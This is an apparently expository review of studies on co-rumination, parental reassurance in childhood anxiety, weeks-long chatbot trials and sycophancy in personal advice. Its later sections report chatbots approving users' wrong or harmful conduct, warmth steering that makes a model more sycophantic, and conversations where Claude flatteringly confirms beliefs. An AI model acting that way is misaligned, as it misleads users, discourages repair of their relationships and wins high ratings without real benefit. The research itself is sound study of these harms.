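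Malamut and Andrews's Finnish study, *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* (2026), also separates confiding from co-rumination. It asked 579 pupils which classmates they discussed their problems or feelings with, and how far each of these conversations resembled co-rumination, for example whether the two kept talking after both knew all the details. Pupils who confided in more classmates had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression (a standardised effect of −0.12). Those who co-ruminated more with these classmates had more symptoms (0.22) but also closer, more satisfying friendships (0.20). The link between confiding and fewer symptoms was weaker in a second survey a few weeks later, but there was still no sign that having people to confide in is bad for teenagers.

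### Conflicting results

*The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (Dong, Qi and Zhao, 2025) combined 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults. The correlation between co-rumination and depressive symptoms was 0.128 (95% CI 0.106 to 0.150). The link is well established but small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. It was no stronger in girls than in boys, which conflicts with the six-month study. The correlation doesn't establish that co-rumination causes depression, since depressed teenagers have more problems to talk about.

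Studies that follow people over time disagree about whether co-rumination predicts later symptoms. A study summarised in Physician's Weekly surveyed 1,205 young American adolescents three times over about a year and found that co-rumination predicted later increases in symptoms. *Clarifying co-rumination* followed 83 girls and found no such effect on depression, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

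A deeper problem with comparing one teenager with another is that they may differ in other ways. Suppose Anna usually scores 4 out of 5 for co-rumination and 12 for depression, while Beth scores 2 and 8. Comparing the two girls makes co-rumination look harmful. But if Anna's depression stays at 12 whether she co-ruminates more or less than usual, the talks probably aren't making her depressed. She may have a harder life than Beth. Researchers can check this by comparing each teenager's own scores at different times.

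Two large studies followed adolescents over time and got different results on whether co-rumination, or going over the same problem again and again with a friend, is linked to depression. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) surveyed 1,504 adolescents seven times over four years. When they co-ruminated more than usual, they were on average more anxious and depressed, but also felt closer to their friends. *More benefits than costs* (2025) surveyed 510 Dutch adolescents four times. They also had better friendships when they co-ruminated more, but they were not more depressed, and co-rumination did not predict later changes in either friendship or depression.

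Co-rumination looks even better in daily reports. In *The link between co-rumination and mood problems in victimized adolescents*, Malamut and Laninga-Wijnen (2026) had 1,669 Finnish pupils fill in a questionnaire on 15 consecutive school days. Bullied pupils' moods were no worse on days when they co-ruminated about the bullying than on days when they were bullied but did not co-ruminate. In one further analysis, which accounted for the severity of the bullying, their moods were better on days when they co-ruminated than on days when they talked to a friend without co-ruminating. But a comparison of single days would miss harm that builds up slowly.

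The evidence for the improvement in friendship is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rise in depression. If the Dutch study is right, teenagers who value these conversations are not mistaken.

Averages may also hide large differences between people. In the seven-survey study, co-rumination only harmed some adolescents and only benefited others. Those whose symptoms rose most when they co-ruminated also gained less closeness, so how they felt about their friends did reflect some of the harm. The type of conversation may also matter. In a study of 313 young people aged 9 to 17, psychologists in Belgium separated co-rumination into brooding together and reflecting together. Among girls, brooding together predicted more depressive symptoms later, while reflecting together predicted fewer. Researchers who combine the two in one score could therefore find harm, benefit or no effect, depending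 on which kind of talk their respondents do more of.

### An experiment with pairs of friends

Tudder and colleagues brought 172 pairs of student friends into the laboratory. One friend in each pair, chosen at random, described their most stressful current problem, and the two talked about it for eight minutes. The researchers told 90 pairs to stay on the topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and discuss the negative emotions in depth. The other 82 pairs talked as they naturally would.

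The pairs told to co-ruminate found the conversation more stressful and upsetting (2.62 against 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 7). But the friends with the problem felt equally understood and cared for in both groups, and their listeners felt more understood and cared for after co-rumination. A rating of how caring the other person had been would not have shown the extra distress.

Women who described a problem also showed a stronger physical sign of threat when told to co-ruminate. Their blood vessels resisted blood flow more during the first minute, though the reaction faded quickly. Tudder and colleagues describe earlier research in which friends who co-ruminated more while discussing a problem had higher cortisol.

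This is the best evidence that co-rumination itself causes distress, but it isn't surprising that people feel worse when told to dig into their negative emotions. Everyone also gave the other person very high scores (6.3 out of 7 on average), which left little room for an increase. People reported their distress by rating how stressful and upsetting the conversation had been, so ratings can detect this distress if they measure stress instead of warmth.

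Friends may also overestimate how much they have achieved. In *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate*, DiGiovanni, Peters and colleagues (2025) had 85 pairs of student friends, most of them women, discuss a problem for eight minutes. Each friend then watched the recording and rated how much they had been ruminating in every 30-second segment. The longer both friends kept ruminating at the same time, the more responsive they found each other and the more they considered the problem solved. Perhaps they had solved it, since a friend's close attention can help. But nobody checked later, and if friends need to discuss the same problem again the next day, they probably haven't solved it.

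Other experimental evidence is scarce. In *Rumination Versus Distraction*, Egan and Smith (2020) tried to make one friend in each of 135 pairs ruminate before a conversation. They used a standard exercise that works well on people who are alone and feeling low, but it had no detectable effect on mood or rumination, so the experiment could not test how rumination affects a friendship.

Even a perfect eight-minute experiment would test only one conversation, not the habit of co-rumination. To test the habit, researchers would have to ask some friends to co-ruminate for months and others not to, which would be hard to justify to an ethics committee. The claim that repetition does harm therefore rests on the surveys, whose results conflict. But van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*,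 found that more support from a best friend was associated with more stress among adolescents who co-ruminated a great deal.

### Reassurance in anxiety disorders

With anxiety, researchers can test the habit more directly by helping families to break it. Suppose a boy is afraid that his mother will die in a car crash. Every night he asks her whether she will be all right, and he calms down when she promises that she will. The usual explanation for why he keeps asking is negative reinforcement, meaning that people repeat whatever stops an unpleasant feeling. The promise brings immediate relief, so he is more likely to ask again the next time he is afraid. He also never finds out that the fear would have passed without it.

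Reassurance of this kind is a form of family accommodation, in which relatives change their routines or behaviour to ease a child's anxiety. Another form is staying at home with a child who is afraid to be left.

Suppose the boy's worry at bedtime is 6 out of 10, and his mother's promise lowers it to 3. But each promise also makes him slightly more dependent on the next, so he starts the following evening 0.1 points more worried. After thirty evenings he starts at 9, and the promise lowers his worry only to 6, where it was before she first reassured him. He could still truthfully say every evening that the promise had helped, because it always lowers his worry by three points.

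The harm is visible only when his worry at the start of each evening is compared over weeks. Measuring it just before and after each promise would miss the harm, because his worry would drop by the same three points every evening. A person who judges replies one at a time, as people do when they rate a chatbot, never sees the comparison over weeks. His mother may at least get tired of answering and wonder whether it is doing any good, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question at any hour for as long as he keeps asking.

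### Training parents to accommodate less

The example assumes that reassurance feeds the anxiety, but anxious children also ask for more reassurance, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence for that assumption. *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz et al., 2020) tested SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), a programme designed to reduce accommodation, in a trial of 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. About half of the families received SPACE, in which a therapist works only with the parents. In the other families, the child had cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches children about anxiety and ways to cope with their worries. These children's parents received only information about the therapy (Hicklin, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*).

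*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes how parents in SPACE first learn to acknowledge the child's fear and to express confidence that the child can cope with it. They then choose one accommodation to reduce, make a detailed plan, and tell the child about it in a letter. Once they have cut back on that one, they choose another. The boy's mother might write that she knows bedtime is frightening, that she is sure he can handle it, and that from Monday she will answer his question only once a night.

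The trial tested whether SPACE was at least roughly as good as therapy for the child, and it was. Anxiety fell by a similar amount in both groups. Open Minds' *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder* reports that children were equally likely to overcome their disorder after 12 sessions of either treatment. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

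Because the researchers assigned families to the treatments at random, the trial is good evidence that changing only the parents' behaviour can help an anxious child about as much as an established therapy does. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less reassurance, because parents also learned to express confidence in their child, which may have helped by itself. Separating the two effects would require another group of parents who learned the supportive statements but kept accommodating their child's anxiety.

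The fall in accommodation during the child's therapy is also ambiguous, because children who become less anxious probably ask for less accommodation. Anxiety fell just as much in that group even though accommodation fell less, so reducing accommodation can't be the only way to treat anxiety. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* notes that adding parent training to the child's therapy has not improved short-term results, though such training doesn't always focus on accommodation.

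*Tele-SPACE* reports that accommodation and children's anxiety also fell when 50 mothers took a group version of the programme by video. The study had no comparison group, so some of those children might have improved anyway. The randomised trial is much stronger evidence, and its results are a fairly good reason not to judge reassurance by the relief it brings on the night. The boy would probably prefer his mother's promise to hearing that she knows he can cope, and he might still prefer it for some time after her new answer had begun to help.

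## Trials that followed chatbot users over weeks

Talking to a chatbot every day might do harm that builds up too slowly to show in any single conversation. Several recent trials have therefore followed chatbot users for weeks, asking them what they thought of the chatbot and how they were doing. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked on two of the largest trials.

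### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials. The first recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, another 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. Both trials randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the person, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on information about the person.

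The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal representation of the conversation. Adding it made the chatbot joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and act like a friend, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. Four versions had the vector added or subtracted at full or half strength, and the fifth was unaltered.

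The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones in the four-week trial. Health is in standard deviations and everything else is in points out of 100. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4* |
| How likeable it was | +5.4* |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3* |
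| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0* |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8* |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5* |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 |

People liked the warmer versions more but did not find them more helpful, and health results were similar across versions. Someone choosing a version by likeability would still have picked a warm one.

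Helpfulness ratings also agreed with the emotional health results when Kirk and colleagues compared topics. People who discussed personal matters rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than people who discussed politics did, and their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month. These are only two comparisons, and someone discussing housing policy may have taken "helpful" to mean just "informative". Still, the results suggest that what a rating question asks about can matter a good deal.

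People preferred the version with half-strength warmth to the full-strength one, which may have seemed false or pushy. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was at a little over a quarter of full strength, not far from the version people liked best.

In a separate test, the steering vector that made the model warmer also made it much more sycophantic, so some of the warm versions' appeal may have come from flattery.

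The appeal of warmth also faded, with people finding the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so at least half of the change came from people getting used to the colder versions. A developer who tested both kinds in a single conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold, but would still have ranked the two correctly because the warmer versions were always rated more engaging.

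### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a milder version of this could happen with chatbots.

They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. This sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by it.

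At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave immediately or stay to say goodbye. 44% stayed, although it took time and earned them no extra money. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the trial with a single conversation, but participants had not been randomly assigned between the two trials. Overall, the warmer versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 4% for the other versions.

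Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

The researchers see early signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one extra person fell into this group. For every 11 people who had personal conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one, one extra person did.

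"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main analysis counted any rise or fall, however small, and the warmer versions started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall. Someone who is a little sad when a month-long study ends may have forgotten about the chatbot a week later. People who used warmer versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and this finding is more convincing because it accounts for their intentions at the start. People who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

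The distinction between liking and wanting matters for ratings because a thumbs up mostly records liking. How often users come back is a closer measure of wanting, but neither measure shows whether they benefit. Friends who co-ruminate can also value their talks and keep having them without feeling better.

### Health after four weeks

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and contact with friends and family. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

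The difference in emotional health between people with warmer and colder chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05). Even an improvement at the top of that range would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The trial was large enough to rule out anything but a tiny average effect, good or bad. For social health, the 95% CI was −0.02 to 0.10.

Both groups used a chatbot, however, so this comparison shows only that warmth made no difference. A month with either kind might still have been better than a month without one. The closest group to one without a chatbot is the people who had only one conversation. Compared with them, people who discussed personal matters for a month were no better off emotionally (0.01 standard deviations, −0.04 to 0.07). People who discussed politics did somewhat better, by a reported 0.09, but the published range (0.08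 to 0.25) is not centred on that figure, so its size is doubtful.

The difference between topics is more reliable because people were randomly assigned what to talk about. Emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of personal conversations than after a month of political ones (−0.11 to −0.01). Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking about personal matters was a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. Being invited every day to discuss their problems may also have kept people thinking about them, but the trial did not test this.

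### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

A month of open conversation may be a poor test if people need a plan. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested advice more directly in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, and one works at Limbic AI, a company that makes mental-health software. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups and had each person talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and GPT-4o had slightly different instructions for each. The ninth group chatted about hobbies.

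About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. More than 60% followed it even when the problem was serious or the advice had large consequences.

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, work and other parts of life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies (−0.09, with a 95% range of −0.15 to −0.03). The researchers call this a temporary reduction in well-being, but part of the gap arose because talking about hobbies had temporarily improved people's mood. By the second session the difference had disappeared (−0.02, −0.07 to 0.04).

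At the second session, people also rated how much the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. Their well-being had also improved more, so the results for people with problems, taken alone, could suggest that the advice had worked.

But the same was true in the hobby group, where people who had followed the chatbot's suggestions valued them about a point more, and improved more in well-being, than those who had not. A man who rings an old friend on a chatbot's advice may feel better because of the call, or he may have rung because he was already feeling better. The second explanation becomes more likely if people who follow a suggestion about board games report the same gain. Or following almost any sensible suggestion may do people some good.

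This trial is weaker evidence against ratings than it may seem, because comparing the two groups' ratings would have given the right answer. The advice group and the hobby group valued the advice about equally, and their well-being was also about the same. It would have been a mistake to treat the advice group's ratings alone as proof of a benefit, as hospitals could have done with the praise for debriefing.

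People were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it was personalised with information about them (77.7% against 73.6%). Their well-being at the second session was also slightly higher (0.05, 0.01 to 0.08), but they still did no better than the hobby group. About 6 to 8% of people in every group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the second session, with no sign that advice made this more common. The researchers had added a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies, so this result may not hold for a chatbot without one.

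### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, hear a neutral voice or hear an expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Neither the mode of conversation nor the topic had a detectable effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

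People who used ChatGPT more did worse on these measures. Heavy use may be harmful, or lonely people may have turned to it more often. Random assignment doesn't rule out either explanation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who already use social chatbots, has the same problem. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people, and through that to lower well-being. But among those who kept using a chatbot, neither how intensely they used it nor their companionship with it directly predicted their later well-being.

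The ChatGPT trial also lost many participants. Of the 1,911 people who completed the opening survey, 981 were in the final analysis, mostly because others had missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked the conversations or felt worse may have been more likely to stop. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who started talking to the chatbot reached the end.

In a later analysis of the same 981 people, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked at whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose an AI, a human, both or neither:

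| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The personal group was keener on AI at the start, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. Personal conversations therefore made people more willing to confide in a chatbot, although the trial found no sign that these conversations made them less lonely. This resembles the increase in wanting that Kirk and colleagues found. However, this result is about what people said they would choose, and most would still have chosen a human.

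ChatGPT's style may have played a part. Users whose feelings it validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, though people who open up more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate.

### Trials that found benefits

Chatbots designed for mental health have had better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to users about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third advises it and owns shares, though the other three led the data collection.

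Students with the app ended up with more positive emotions than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress. The improvements were statistically significant, but often only just, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 for positive emotion, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and general flourishing.

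Cachia and colleagues asked students what using the app had been like, and 58% mentioned better well-being without being prompted. The researchers take this as support for their other results. The comparison with the waiting list is much better evidence than this praise, because almost all the women in Melbourne also called their debriefing helpful.

Researchers have also tested therapy chatbots on people with symptoms of mental health problems. *The Digital Mirror*, a review, cites a trial by Heinz and colleagues of 210 patients with depression, anxiety or other problems among the evidence that such chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* includes a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19.

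*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found a larger effect on depression (0.40, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.62) but almost none on anxiety (0.03, −0.09 to 0.15). Whether a chatbot helps may therefore depend on whether the user is depressed or anxious.

Some studies have no comparison group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tracked people during their first four weeks with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where Van Swearingen and Hull work. Many of these people would probably have improved in four weeks without Ash.

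### Why the results differ

The benefit a trial finds depends heavily on what the comparison group does. Suppose any friendly conversation raises well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, whether or not it is about a problem. A trial with a waiting list would correctly find a benefit of 0.2, while one that compared advice with a chat about hobbies would correctly find none. People on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which may affect how they say they feel.

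Trials of therapy chatbots often had weak comparisons of this kind. In the meta-analysis of 18 trials, five used a waiting list and two gave the comparison group nothing, although several gave people something to read. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* made a stronger comparison, between an AI app and digital workbooks that taught the same kind of therapy, in 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. It also measured app use separately from symptoms, which is sensible because people may use an app more without benefiting more.

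Kirk and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations left people no better off than a single session. If any friendly conversation helped, the month should have helped more, so comparison groups can't fully explain the results.

Differences between the participants may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Kirk and Luettgau and their colleagues recruited from the general population, where many people feel fine and have less room to improve than patients with depression. The Flourish students were not patients either, and their depression and anxiety did not improve. Flourish mostly improved positive feelings and social life, so the trials agree more than their headlines suggest. The agreement is only partial, because Kirk and colleagues also measured well-being and loneliness.

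The chatbot's design could also matter. Flourish suggests things for people to do, often with others, and therapy chatbots teach exercises that users can repeat, whereas a general chatbot mostly talks. Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of GPT-4o instructions based partly on psychological therapies. These made no difference to well-being, but a few instructions for one 20-minute conversation provide much less than a course of therapy would.

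*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of chatbot in a pilot trial. It assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. With about 60 people in each group, such a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the average benefits in either meta-analysis.

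Companies had a stake in several of these trials, which is a reason to trust the favourable ones somewhat less. But OpenAI staff also helped write the study that linked heavier ChatGPT use to worse outcomes.

Another limitation is the age of the models. Llama-3.1-70B and the version of GPT-4o that gave the advice both date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. They may give better advice, but they may also be better at making people like them. Shi and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, along with GPT-4o, but only in five-minute conversations about emotional experiences, and they measured people's opinions rather than their later well-being.

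In these experiments, participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Those who got an AI found the conversation more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did, but only if they had wanted an AI. When another AI model scored the chatbot's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between those who had wanted an AI and those who had wanted a human. People therefore seem to have rated similar replies differently depending on whom they had hoped to talk to.

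## Chatbot replies that take the user's side

People may also rate a reply highly because it agrees with them. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister about who should look after their mother, and asks a chatbot whether she went too far. She would probably enjoy hearing that she was right to be angry and her sister was being selfish. That could be true, but the chatbot has only her account. If the reply is wrong, she may put off an apology that would have ended the quarrel.

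A friend could comfort her by saying that a row like that would upset anyone, without saying whose fault it was. Research on sycophancy in personal advice is mostly about chatbots that go further and approve of what the user did.

### How often chatbots approve

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on three sets of messages. Another AI model judged whether each reply approved or disapproved of the user's conduct, and the researchers left out replies that did neither.

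On ordinary requests for advice, people approved of the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They approved of the poster's conduct 51% of the time, although the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. When prompts described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

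The headline result is that the models approved 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average gap in the first two sets, in percentage points, because the forum's approval rate was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rate was zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would have looked sycophantic. The gap on ordinary requests for advice doesn't have this problem and is almost as large.

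In one example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

How much approval is too much depends partly on what people use a chatbot for. In their response to a letter about the research, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. No single human role is therefore an ideal comparison.

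### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four situations from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to get either approval or disapproval of their conduct.

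The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. Every difference is statistically significant.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
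| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approving replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise, but people rated them as better advice. A developer choosing replies by rated quality would have picked the approving ones in all three experiments. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them, but willingness to make amends was still about 10% lower.

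Participants' messages to the other person showed the same pattern. After disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval. Participants risked little by apologising in an experiment, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than choosing a number on a scale.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, making it either warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how highly they rated the reply. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbot was also more sycophantic, so it was hard to tell whether people liked the warmth or the sycophancy. In the first experiment, people responded to the approval. But they read only one short reply, and warmth may matter more in a long conversation.

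In the second experiment, people who believed another person had written the reply rated it higher than those who believed an AI had written it. But approving replies affected both groups' judgements about equally, so believing that the advice came from an AI didn't protect people from its influence.

People may not notice that a chatbot is taking their side. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. The models rarely wrote outright that the user was right. When one user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

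Asking users whether a chatbot agreed with them too readily might reveal a problem that ratings of quality hide. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated the highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than the others, by 2.32 standard deviations.

The biggest weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Suppose people would rate their belief that they were right at 4.5 without any advice. If approval raised that rating to 5 and disapproval lowered it to 4, the two groups would differ by one point. They would also differ by one point if approval had no effect and disapproval lowered the rating to 3.5, but in that case the approving chatbot would have done no harm. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

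The Reddit forum had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged the real ones in the third experiment. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that disapproved of their conduct may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with the other person or felt better.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

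Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made the missing comparison between a version of GPT-4o instructed to support the user's views and one instructed to stay impartial and present several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from disapproval. But the experiment did not test whether people were willing to apologise, which is different from how much they blamed the other person.

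In another experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic version scored higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and esteem support (0.73), but not reliably higher for informational support (0.07). A developer who asked only about informational support would therefore have had no reason to prefer the sycophantic version.

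Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were particularly likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. Almost half preferred one of the other versions, so giving everyone the most popular one would disappoint many people.

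The preference also lasted through a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who used the sycophantic version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and they felt increasingly understood. Their general mood was no better, and they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. The researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the difference may be smaller in everyday use.

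### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments can control what a chatbot says, but the users are paid to take part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. The quarrelling sister's conversation could have all three. If the chatbot confirms her suspicion that her sister is after the inheritance, that is reality distortion potential. If she lets it decide whether her sister is a bad person, that is value judgment distortion potential. If it writes a message cutting off contact and she sends it unchanged, that is action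 distortion potential.

The word "potential" matters because Sharma and colleagues could see only the conversation and usually could not tell whether it had done any harm. The sister may really be after the inheritance, and the message may express exactly what the user wants to say.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels. Severe cases were rare. In a summary of the research, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by sycophantically confirming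 what the user already thought, and users often asked for this.

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% had received a thumbs up. For each of the three forms, the rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

Timing could explain part of the difference. Users gave a thumbs up to about 74% of conversations in late 2024 but 84% by October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Suppose the classifier flagged 1% of conversations in an early month, when 75% of all conversations got a thumbs up, and 3% in a late month of the same size, when 83% did. Even if disempowerment potential had no effect on ratings, 81% of the flagged conversations would get a thumbs up, compared with 79% overall. Sharma and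 colleagues found the same pattern across topics, which makes it less likely that flagged conversations happened to be about more popular subjects. Comparing conversations from the same month would address the timing problem.

### When a rating can detect harm

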